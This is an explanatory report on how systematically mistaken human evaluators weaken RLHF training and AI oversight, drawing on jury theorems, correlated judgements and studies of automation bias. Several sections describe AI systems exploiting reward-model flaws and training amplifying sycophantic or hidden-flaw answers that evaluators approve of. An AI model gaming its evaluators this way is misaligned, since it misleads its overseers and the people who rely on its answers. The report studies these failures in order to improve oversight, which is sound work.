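# Eliciting correct judgements from systematically mistaken human evaluators, and what this means for overseeing AI

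## How human judgements are used to train and check AI systems

Developers use human judgements both to train AI systems and to check them. During training, people compare or rate a system's answers, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. People also check the finished system by looking for harmful answers, trying to provoke bad behaviour and marking its performance on tests. Both uses depend on people recognising good answers. They often do, but on some questions most people make the same mistake, and a developer who trusts the majority trains that mistake into the system.

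Economists and psychologists have faced a version of this problem in surveys, forecasts and expert panels where nobody had the correct answers to check against. They designed payment schemes that reward honest answers, and ways of combining answers that can sometimes identify the correct one when only a well-informed minority knows it. How useful these methods are for training and checking AI depends on how developers collect and use human judgements.

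### The feedback loop

The standard method for training AI systems on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; November 2026 version) divides it into three steps. The developer teaches a language model to answer questions, trains a second model on human preferences, and then uses the second model's scores to improve the first.

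The first step, training the model on questions paired with good answers, is necessary because a raw language model only continues text. When Lambert gave one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida and a treaty on plant varieties.

Next, the model produces two or more answers to one question, and an evaluator (a person who judges an answer, whether for research, for pay or to train an AI system) chooses between them. The evaluator may mark a five-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or give a thumbs up or down. Developers favour comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public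 dataset called PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the evaluator preferred that answer.

From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, its score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

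$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula makes the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model takes the place of human evaluators, who need not read any of these answers.

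The formula does not account for whether an answer is true. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong. Suppose that 70 of 100 evaluators prefer a wrong answer to a right one. For that pair alone, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If the developer asks 10,000 evaluators and 70% still prefer the wrong answer, the lead is still 0.85, but the developer has measured it more precisely.

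*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies two strong assumptions behind RLHF, that evaluators recognise good performance and that reward models represent the evaluators' preferences faithfully. Reward models sometimes misrepresent those preferences, and a system under heavy training can learn to exploit the flaws in its reward model. Liu and colleagues describe the usual precaution, which is to penalise the language model for drifting too far from how it was after the first step. But when the evaluators are wrong, a more faithful reward model doesn't help, because it also reproduces their mistakes more faithfully.

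Human comparisons are no longer the only training signal. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer and reward the system directly. Elsewhere, developers have one AI model judge another's answers, sometimes using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that question. Lambert estimates that, for 2026, one human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. Even so, Lambert finds that AI feedback has not replaced human data, and offers the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is the opposite. More data reduces noise, but it does not remove biases that evaluators share. Lambert's chapter on preference data, however, lists several such biases in human evaluators. They give too much weight to an answer's opening words, and they favour length, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that repeat their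 own opinions.

Checking a system also takes human judgement. In the document published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that filters for harmful text and benchmarks that rank models rely on human judgements too. It argues that all of these uses assume human judgements yield a valid signal when properly aggregated. It also cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures on how much their evaluators agreed with one another. Such figures would expose careless work but not a mistake shared by all the evaluators, since they would agree on the wrong answer.

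### Random error and systematic error

The ground truth about an answer is the fact that makes a judgement of it right or wrong, whether or not anyone can look that fact up. If a program leaks its users' passwords, the judgement that it is secure is wrong even if no reviewer has noticed the leak.

Suppose ten evaluators review a program that contains ten flaws, and each overlooks exactly one. If each overlooks a different flaw, nine people still report each flaw, and the combined review is complete. If all ten overlook the same flaw, perhaps because spotting it takes knowledge of a software library that none of them has used, the combined review misses it, and the developer sees ten reviewers in perfect agreement. The individual evaluators are equally good in both cases, since each finds nine of the ten flaws.

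The first group makes random errors, which differ from evaluator to evaluator and shrink when the developer pools many judgements. The second group makes a systematic error, which pushes evaluators the same way on a question, so that pooling more judgements does not remove it. With numerical ratings the split is easy to write down. Let every evaluator's rating equal the true quality plus a shared error $b$ plus an independent personal error that averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ ratings then has an expected squared error of

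$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, a single evaluator has an expected squared error of 5. Ten evaluators reduce it to 1.4 and a hundred to 1.04, but adding more never brings it below 1. The jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting large majorities, assumes that evaluators err independently and that each is right more often than not.

Random and systematic errors also affect a reward model differently. Suppose evaluators prefer the right answer 80% of the time, but one click in ten lands on the wrong button at random. The right answer's share falls to 74%. It still scores higher than the wrong answer, though by a smaller margin, and the developer can estimate that margin more precisely by collecting more data. A systematic error can make the wrong answer score higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about biases that come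 from an evaluator's condition while working, which evaluators with similar working conditions may share. A reward model is likely to learn such a bias, because the bias is always in the same direction for a given type of question. In the paper's illustration, a bias moves the preference between two equally good answers from 50% to 53%. This shifts the score by only about 0.12, but the last step of training rewards the system for higher-scoring answers, so it can make the bias more visible in what the system writes.

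*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tested the effect of rating errors with simulated evaluators, corrupting part of the ratings and then training models to predict preferences from them. When 30% of the data carried random variation of three points, the models still explained more than half of the variation in preferences. Consistent shifts of up to two points and a habit of avoiding extreme scores did more harm, and at 50% corruption the share explained fell below 40%. The experiment supports the claim that consistent errors do more harm than random ones, but it gives little indication of how much more, because the two percentages come from different amounts of corruption and the simulated evaluators had skewed rating habits rather than a shared false belief.

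Real evaluators make many errors on hard material. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, with and without AI assistance, on 3,957 items for which they had reliable reference answers. The tasks included recognising deception by an AI model and spotting unsafe plans by an AI agent. Without assistance, the most common answer among three evaluators was right on 62.5% of the items. This figure is for difficult cases, because the researchers chose datasets on which AI models scored below 70%. It also reflects both random and systematic errors, since combining three votes removes only a little of the random error.

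### What an evaluator believes and what is true

Economists describe an evaluator's knowledge in terms of probability. The prior is the probability the evaluator gives to a claim before looking at the case. The private signal is evidence or an impression that the evaluator has and others may lack. The posterior is the probability the evaluator gives to the claim after taking the signal into account.

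Say that 30 of every 100 programs from some AI system contain a serious flaw, and that the evaluator knows this. Reading a flawed program leaves the evaluator uneasy 80% of the time. Reading a sound one does so 20% of the time. Of 100 programs, then, 24 flawed ones and 14 sound ones cause unease. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for an uneasy evaluator:

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{uneasy}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

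The signal has moved the evaluator from 30% to 63%. Had the program caused no unease, the posterior would have dropped to about 10%.

If a second evaluator is also uneasy, the combined probability depends on whether the two impressions arose independently, which a vote count doesn't show. It should rise to 87% if they did, but stay at 63% if both evaluators are uneasy only because of the same misleading comment in the code.

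A report is honest if it states what the evaluator believes, and correct if it matches the ground truth. The uneasy evaluator who reports "probably flawed" is honest but wrong in the 14 of those 38 cases where the program is sound. If the evaluator feels uneasy but marks the program as sound to avoid writing an explanation, the report is dishonest but correct in the same 14 cases.

The ten reviewers who all missed the same flaw had already said what they honestly thought, so paying them to do so would have changed nothing. Payment can make people read more carefully and can remove a reason to lie or guess, but it cannot by itself give them knowledge of a library they have never used.

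### The problem as the Alignment Project poses it

As AI systems take on work that evaluators could not do themselves, the evaluators are more likely to lack the knowledge needed to judge it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a job requires. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. These methods are still mostly a subject of research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production.

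The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supports research on systematic errors in human judgements of AI through the Alignment Project, a fund that totals £27 million according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the part of the Project's research agenda on human supervision, describes a problem under the heading "systematic human error". An AI model produces text, code or actions, and one or more people express preferences about them, sometimes stating how confident they are. The developer then trains the model on those preferences. Three further conditions make the problem hard.

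The outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. For example, it may take a year to learn whether a piece of advice turns out well or badly. This condition excludes questions of pure taste, on which a majority could hardly be mistaken.

The people who judge a model's output have less information about the task than the model does. In AISI's example, evaluators reading a piece of code cannot tell whether or how it will run. Hiring more evaluators of the same kind does not supply the missing information.

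The evaluators may have AI assistants, but the assistants are also less expert than the model, so no one can get the right answer by asking a better judge.

AISI lists several reasons why people might introduce systematic error into training, including idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Pooling judgements from a large enough group averages out much of the effect of priors that vary from person to person, but it can't correct a moral blind spot that the whole society shares.

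AISI treats getting good outputs from such judges as a problem of mechanism design. This branch of economics designs rules, such as auctions, votes and payments, under which people with private information and their own interests produce a result the designer wants. Most of the field deals with people who know something and may prefer to hide or distort it, whereas the evaluators in AISI's problem may be willing to tell the truth but not know it.

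## Systematic error: why independent evaluators agree on a wrong answer

The usual remedy for unreliable judgement is to ask more people. The mathematics behind this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which gives conditions under which a majority is more reliable than any of its members. The same mathematics shows that a majority can also be much less reliable than its members.

### The jury theorem

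Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with the same probability $p$, and they err independently, so one person's mistake is no clue to whether the next person will make one. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, the probability of a correct majority rises toward 1 as the group grows. Three people who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 64.8% of the time, and 101 such people do so about 98% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

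Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the theorem by adding two voters to an existing group. The newcomers can change the result only if the vote was as close as possible. If the right answer led by one vote, it loses only if both newcomers are wrong. If it trailed by one, it wins only if both are right. For a group of $n = 2m+1$ people, the net change in the majority's chance of being right is

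$$\binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, which happens whenever $p$ is below one half. Extra voters therefore help when people tend to be right about a question and hurt when they tend to be wrong.

A developer who tests a pool of evaluators usually learns their average accuracy over many questions, which can hide the questions on which most of them are wrong. Suppose that each evaluator is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, or 60% of the time overall. The majority vote of 101 independent evaluators is almost always right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones. Its overall accuracy is about 51%, so the developer would do better to pick one evaluator at random.

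In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann describe a dilemma for anyone applying Condorcet's result. If we fix the question and everything that influences all the voters, their errors are plausibly independent, but on some questions their accuracy will be below one half. If we average over questions instead, their accuracy looks good, but their errors are no longer independent, because a hard question makes every voter more likely to err.

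Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid this problem with a theorem that has a weaker assumption and a weaker conclusion. It assumes only that accuracy is a given distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below. Larger groups then do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit, which is the share of questions on which people tend to be right plus half the share on which they do no better than a coin toss. The example with 80% and 40% fails even this assumption because it has no questions at 60% to balance the ones at 40%, which is why the majority could do worse than one of its members.

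### How many independent votes a crowd is worth

Votes are correlated if one evaluator's mistake makes another's more likely. Let each vote have variance $v$, and let every pair of votes have correlation $r$. The average of $n$ votes then has variance

$$\frac{v\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

An average of $m$ independent votes would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

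$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At a correlation of 0.2, 101 votes count as about five. Adding 900 more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$.

| Correlation between votes | Effective number, 101 votes | Effective number, 1,001 votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1,001 | none |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
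| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A developer can raise the effective number of independent evaluators by recruiting people who are likely to make different mistakes. Replacing people with language models may not do this, because the models' errors are also correlated.

The effective number reflects variance, which is how much the crowd's average would change if the developer recruited a different crowd of the same kind. It does not measure bias. In the example with 80% and 40%, the votes have a correlation of one sixth across all the questions, so 101 of them count as 5.7 independent votes. Five independent votes at 60% accuracy would give a correct majority 68% of the time, but the actual majority is right only 51% of the time. On the harder questions alone, the votes may be independent of one another. In that case, the effective number is the full 101, but the majority is wrong 98% of the time.

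When personal errors are correlated, $n_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $n$ in the earlier formula for numerical ratings, $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$. The shared error $b$ stays the same.

### Evidence that misleads everyone

Evaluators who never communicate can still make the same mistake if they all look at the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Each juror concludes that the hair's owner must have been there. Adding jurors would not correct the mistake, because they would draw the same conclusion from the same hair.

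In their model, the facts influence what evidence turns up, and the jurors see only that evidence when they vote. The ideal interpretation of the evidence is the one a perfectly competent observer would give without knowing the facts. A juror's competence is the probability of matching that interpretation. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to reach the ideal interpretation, but that interpretation is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

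Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases and each juror interprets it correctly 60% of the time. One juror then reaches the true verdict 58% of the time. A majority of 101 jurors does so 88% of the time, and no jury, however large, can exceed 90%.

Dietrich and List also show why such votes are not independent. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors in a row vote "not guilty". In Condorcet's model, these votes don't change the chance that the eleventh juror votes wrongly. In the model with shared evidence, they make it more likely that the evidence is misleading. With the numbers above, that probability rises from 10% to about 86%, and the chance that the eleventh juror also votes wrongly rises from 42% to 57%.

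The model also limits the confidence that a large majority can justify. Suppose guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and a court requires a 95% probability of guilt to convict. If jurors are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a 55 to 46 vote for guilt is enough, because it makes guilt 97% likely. If they share evidence that misleads in one case out of ten, even a unanimous vote cannot raise the probability above 90%, and Dietrich and List point out that a jury of ten million would not help. Near-unanimity among evaluators who all read the same AI answer therefore gives a developer weaker support for that answer than it appears to.

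Giving evaluators different evidence can help when adding more evaluators cannot. Condorcet's result could hold if each juror had a separate piece of evidence, and a developer can sometimes come close to arranging this. One evaluator might run a program while another reads the documentation of the libraries it uses and a third checks its output against an older program. Even then, Dietrich and Spiekermann warn of hidden common causes. Doctors who run separate tests on one patient may all get wrong results because of something unusual in that patient's body.

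### A shared prior

People with different evidence can also agree on a wrong answer if they all start from the same strong assumption. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017), a review of research on group decisions, describes how doctors in the middle of the last century sent large numbers of children to have their tonsils removed. In 1938 a committee of Britain's Medical Research Council had already concluded that the operation tended to be "a routine prophylactic ritual", but surgeons were so convinced of its benefits that the report did not sway them. The doctors saw different children but shared a belief about what children in general needed.

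A strong prior can lead a majority to the wrong answer even when the prior is accurate and everyone reasons correctly. Suppose the earlier evaluators, who feel uneasy about 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones, know that only 10% of the programs are flawed, rather than 30%. Unease then raises the probability of a flaw to only about 31%, so "sound" remains the better guess, and every evaluator votes for it whether uneasy or not. They are right about the 90% of programs that are sound but miss every flawed one, however many evaluators vote.

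Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a related difficulty, the problem of incredible truths. If the truth is very specific, such as a global temperature rise of exactly 2.3 degrees, most people will fail to recognise it, even if they are usually right to reject such specific claims.

In the example of the flawed programs, the developer loses useful information by asking for a verdict. If 101 evaluators read a flawed program, all of them honestly report that it is probably sound, but about 81 feel uneasy, compared with about 20 for a sound program. A developer who asked about unease instead could tell flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, provided that the evaluators formed their impressions independently.

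### A shared intuition

Some questions lead most people to the same wrong answer. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* gives the example of Los Angeles, which lies east of Reno, Nevada, although most people believe it lies to the west. Presumably people reason that Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast and Nevada is inland, but the California coast runs far to the east as it goes south.

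Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, used bets on American football to test whether money, expertise and experience correct such intuitions. The bets used a point spread, which is a number of points subtracted from the favoured team's score (*Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, 2019). If the spread is seven, a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than seven. An accurate spread makes a bet on either team about equally good.

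The researchers recruited enthusiastic fans from different parts of the United States, who bet more than $20,000 over a season of professional games. The researchers set the spreads too high, so betting on the underdog was usually the better choice. According to the University of Chicago's announcement of the study, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans picked favourites 89% of the time. Even after the researchers warned them that the spreads were too high, they picked favourites 83% of the time.

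The fans also got worse as the season went on, even though they could see the game results. Simmons and colleagues think the fans explained their wins and losses in a way that reinforced going with their intuition.

Simmons describes that intuition on the blog Data Colada. Fans first ignore the point spread and answer the simpler question of which team will win. The answer is usually the favourite, and people rarely abandon a first impression. Each fan can settle on the favourite this way without hearing another's opinion.

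Changing the question worked better than the warning. When the researchers asked fans to estimate how many points one team would win by, the estimates were unbiased and implied much better bets. A fan who has to give a number can't just name the likely winner. Evaluators who compare two AI answers may similarly answer a different question from the one asked, for instance by choosing the more readable answer when the developer asked which is more accurate.

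However, asking for numbers does not always remove a shared bias. In *Goal-line oracles*, a study of English football, participants predicted each team's expected goals, a measure of the quality of its scoring chances. Their predictions were too high for the six biggest clubs and too low for the others. The findings of Simmons and colleagues are therefore good evidence that the wording of a question can create a systematic error, but not that numerical questions in general avoid one.

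### Seeing other people's answers

Evaluators can also make each other's mistakes more alike. According to *A normative theory of luck*, people set aside their own belief for a popular one either because they think others know more or because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. Reports changed out of discomfort are no longer honest. People who defer to others' knowledge may still report honestly, but the crowd then contains less independent information than its size suggests.

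Even a little copying can make a large group no more accurate than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a classic model in which each person copies a single opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone. If people copy the leader 10% of the time and the leader is wrong, each of them is still right with probability $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, so the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right. If they copy 20% of the time, this probability falls to 0.48, and the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is.

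In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing reported an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as population densities and numbers of crimes, revising each estimate several times for money. Some students saw no one else's answers, while others saw the average or every individual estimate. Those who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate. An outsider would have been wrong to take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

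In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found a large benefit from a different kind of influence, group discussion. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again individually.

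The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 initial answers from the people in those 280 groups. Answering a second time could not alone explain this, because on questions people had not discussed, averages of their revised answers had errors less than 3% smaller than averages of their initial answers.

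Discussion affected both kinds of error. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' initial estimates, though the evidence for this is modest ($p = 0.03$). Opinions converged within each group, as they had in Zurich, but the groups' answers moved further apart, so averaging across several groups cancelled more of the error. When Navajas and colleagues took one revised answer from each of five different groups, their average was more accurate than the average of all the initial answers in the auditorium.

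The results from Zurich and Buenos Aires diverge partly because the students in Zurich saw other people's numbers but not their reasons, whereas participants in Buenos Aires could argue. Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the Buenos Aires groups' answers with seven simple rules, including taking the median and following the most confident member, but the groups' actual answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the most important part of reaching agreement. Bang and Frith similarly suggest that discussion lets people judge the evidence behind an opinion, and that a good argument tends to sway them more than confidence does.

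The other difference is that each group in Buenos Aires talked only among its own members, so a mistake in one group could not spread to the other 279. If all the participants had followed a single discussion, they might have converged on one error, with no other groups' answers to offset it.

People knew something relevant to these questions and could recognise a good argument. Somebody who remembers how many floors the Eiffel Tower's neighbours have can help four others make a better guess. But if five evaluators all lack the knowledge to see a flaw in a program, none of them can supply it to the others. Discussion can also spread a misleading argument, particularly if the person making it is persuasive.

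### Confidence follows the consensus

If some evaluators know more than others, giving more weight to the confident ones works when confident people are more often right. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that this is true for many questions, but that confidence follows the popular answer more closely than the correct one. People who choose the majority answer are more confident than those who don't, even when the majority is wrong.

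Koriat's explanation is that people answer by recalling a few considerations from a largely shared stock, and feel confident if most of those considerations point the same way. As a simplified example, suppose that 60% of the shared considerations point to the wrong answer. Each person draws five at random, chooses the answer that most of them support, and reports the fraction that support it as their confidence.

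In this model, 68% of people choose the wrong answer, with an average confidence of 72%, while the 32% who are right average only 66%. Weighting each vote by confidence therefore raises the wrong answer's share from 68% to 70%. If the developer counts only the people who are completely confident, because all five of their considerations agreed, the wrong answer's share rises to 88%. If 60% of the considerations had pointed to the right answer instead, the same calculations would have favoured it by just as much, and evaluators would have felt just as sure.

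In experiments published in 2012, Koriat paired up people who had never met and took the more confident member's answer. This did better than the more accurate member alone on questions that most people got right, but on questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the individuals, and taking the less confident answer would have been better. To choose the right rule, the developer would need to know which kind of question it was, and there is a proof that votes and confidence ratings alone cannot always show this.

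Choosing evaluators for their confidence has another drawback. In *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, Shirasuna and Honda (2023) collected answers and confidence ratings from about 300 people in Japan. Some judged which of two cities had more people, and others judged which country a city was in. The researchers then used these answers to simulate groups that decided by majority.

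People's confidence on a question helped predict their accuracy on that question, but often not on another. Groups selected for their confidence on a few initial questions generally did well on those questions, but their accuracy sometimes dropped sharply on new ones, especially when the researchers had used only one question to select them. Highly confident people also tended to agree more on the new questions, so their mistakes were less likely to cancel out in a majority vote. Shirasuna and Honda recommend including people with a mix of confidence levels when it is uncertain which questions the group will face.

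## How AI answers mislead the people who evaluate them

People who evaluate an AI system's answers can make all the shared mistakes described so far, and the system adds two more sources of error. People tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong. And because developers train the system on people's approval, it can learn to give the wrong answers that people approve of.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

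Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check AI answers on subjects they know little about, where both biases are likely.

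Recchia and colleagues began by re-examining an encouraging result from 2022. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In the transcripts for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, Recchia and colleagues found that people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up with the wrong one. Those who sent none did best. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The transcripts don't prove this, since harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

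Such a strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7$, or 79%, which is nine points more than the model alone. This gain comes entirely from questions that the person already knew and the model got wrong, so it disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

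For a preliminary experiment, the researchers therefore chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Half of them first read a one-turn debate, in which the model argued once for each answer. Participants who only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Those who also read the debate were right 73% of the time, but the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

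The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The researchers also read 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer despite the model's original mistake. In 40 of them, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time.

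The main study gave people more time and access to other sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each possible answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

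GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without its research questions and 73% with them, which is not a significant difference. They each did about 16 hours of research, but would have scored slightly higher as a group by accepting every answer. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

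After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as well as its right ones, though the increase was smaller for the wrong ones. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A small increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research exposes a fifth of wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the probability should rise to $0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8)$, or about 79%. People show confirmation bias when they treat any detail that fits the answer as strong support for it, as Recchia and colleagues suspect their participants did. With or without that bias, people who honestly report their confidence after such a search will tend to become more confident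 in the same wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues write that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They used questions with two possible answers and non-expert evaluators, and they did not test debates of several turns. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that when people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10% compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Such comparisons depend heavily on how often the adviser is right. In several earlier studies, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so people who simply trusted it did badly. It is harder for debate to improve on an adviser that is right 75% of the time.

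A good record may also increase people's trust in an AI system more than it would increase their trust in a person. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), advisers tried to persuade participants to accept particular answers. A history of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. The benefit of being right was clearest for human advisers.

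### Fluent answers and readable reasoning

Evaluators who cannot check an answer's content may judge it by how well it reads. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people rate answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the difficulty of the material may not be the only cause of this shift.

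Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Showing this text to evaluators may not help, because people can misunderstand what it reveals about how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compared 80 people's interpretations of such text with the process the model had actually followed, and found that they were right 29% of the time. Neither a scientific or technical background nor long deliberation made a difference, and nobody did much better than the rest. The paper concludes that the way people read the text does not fit the model's process, which would be a systematic error. Similar scores alone do not establish that, because people can be equally inaccurate while making different mistakes.

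### How training can make a rare error common

These studies concern answers that already exist. Training on human approval can also change which wrong answers a system gives. The argument has three premises:

1. Some wrong answers look right to nearly every evaluator, and the system occasionally produces one.
2. Developers reward the system for answers that evaluators approve of.
3. Training makes highly rewarded answers more frequent.

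If all of these hold, training can make wrong answers that look right more frequent too.

Suppose that 1% of the answers a system might give to a question contain a flaw that nobody notices. Suppose also that evaluators prefer answers with this flaw, perhaps because an invented statistic reads better than an admission of doubt. A developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the one that evaluators like best will then choose a flawed answer about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of the 100 contains the flaw is $1 - 0.99^{100}$.

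If the flawed answers look as good as the right ones, but no better, the result depends on how often the system answers correctly. In the table below, evaluators reject every visibly wrong answer and like all the others equally.

| Right answers | Answers with a hidden flaw | Visibly wrong answers | Hidden flaws among approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 49% | 2% |
| 9% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
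| 1% | 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 91% |

Rejecting visibly wrong answers does a lot of good and little harm when the system often gets the question right, but when the question is very hard, most of the answers that remain have hidden flaws.

Training on a reward model has a similar effect, but the penalty for drifting from the original model limits it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal case, in which training finds the best possible balance between a high score and little drift. If the original model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the reward model scores it $r(y)$, the trained model gives it with probability

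$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high scores, and a heavier penalty makes it smaller. Suppose the original model gives a flawed answer 1% of the time, and 70% of evaluators prefer that answer to any alternative. Its score is then 0.85 higher than the others, as calculated earlier. Training raises its frequency to 2.3% at $\beta = 1$, 41% at $\beta = 5$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$. But if the original model never gives the flawed answer, its frequency stays at zero whatever the value of $\beta$.

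A flaw can spread even if it convinces only 70% of evaluators, so the argument doesn't need wrong answers that look right to nearly everyone. Shared misconceptions, such as the belief that Los Angeles is west of Reno, can be at least that common. The argument also assumes that developers reward approval, which is clearly true of RLHF, although approval is no longer the only source of reward.

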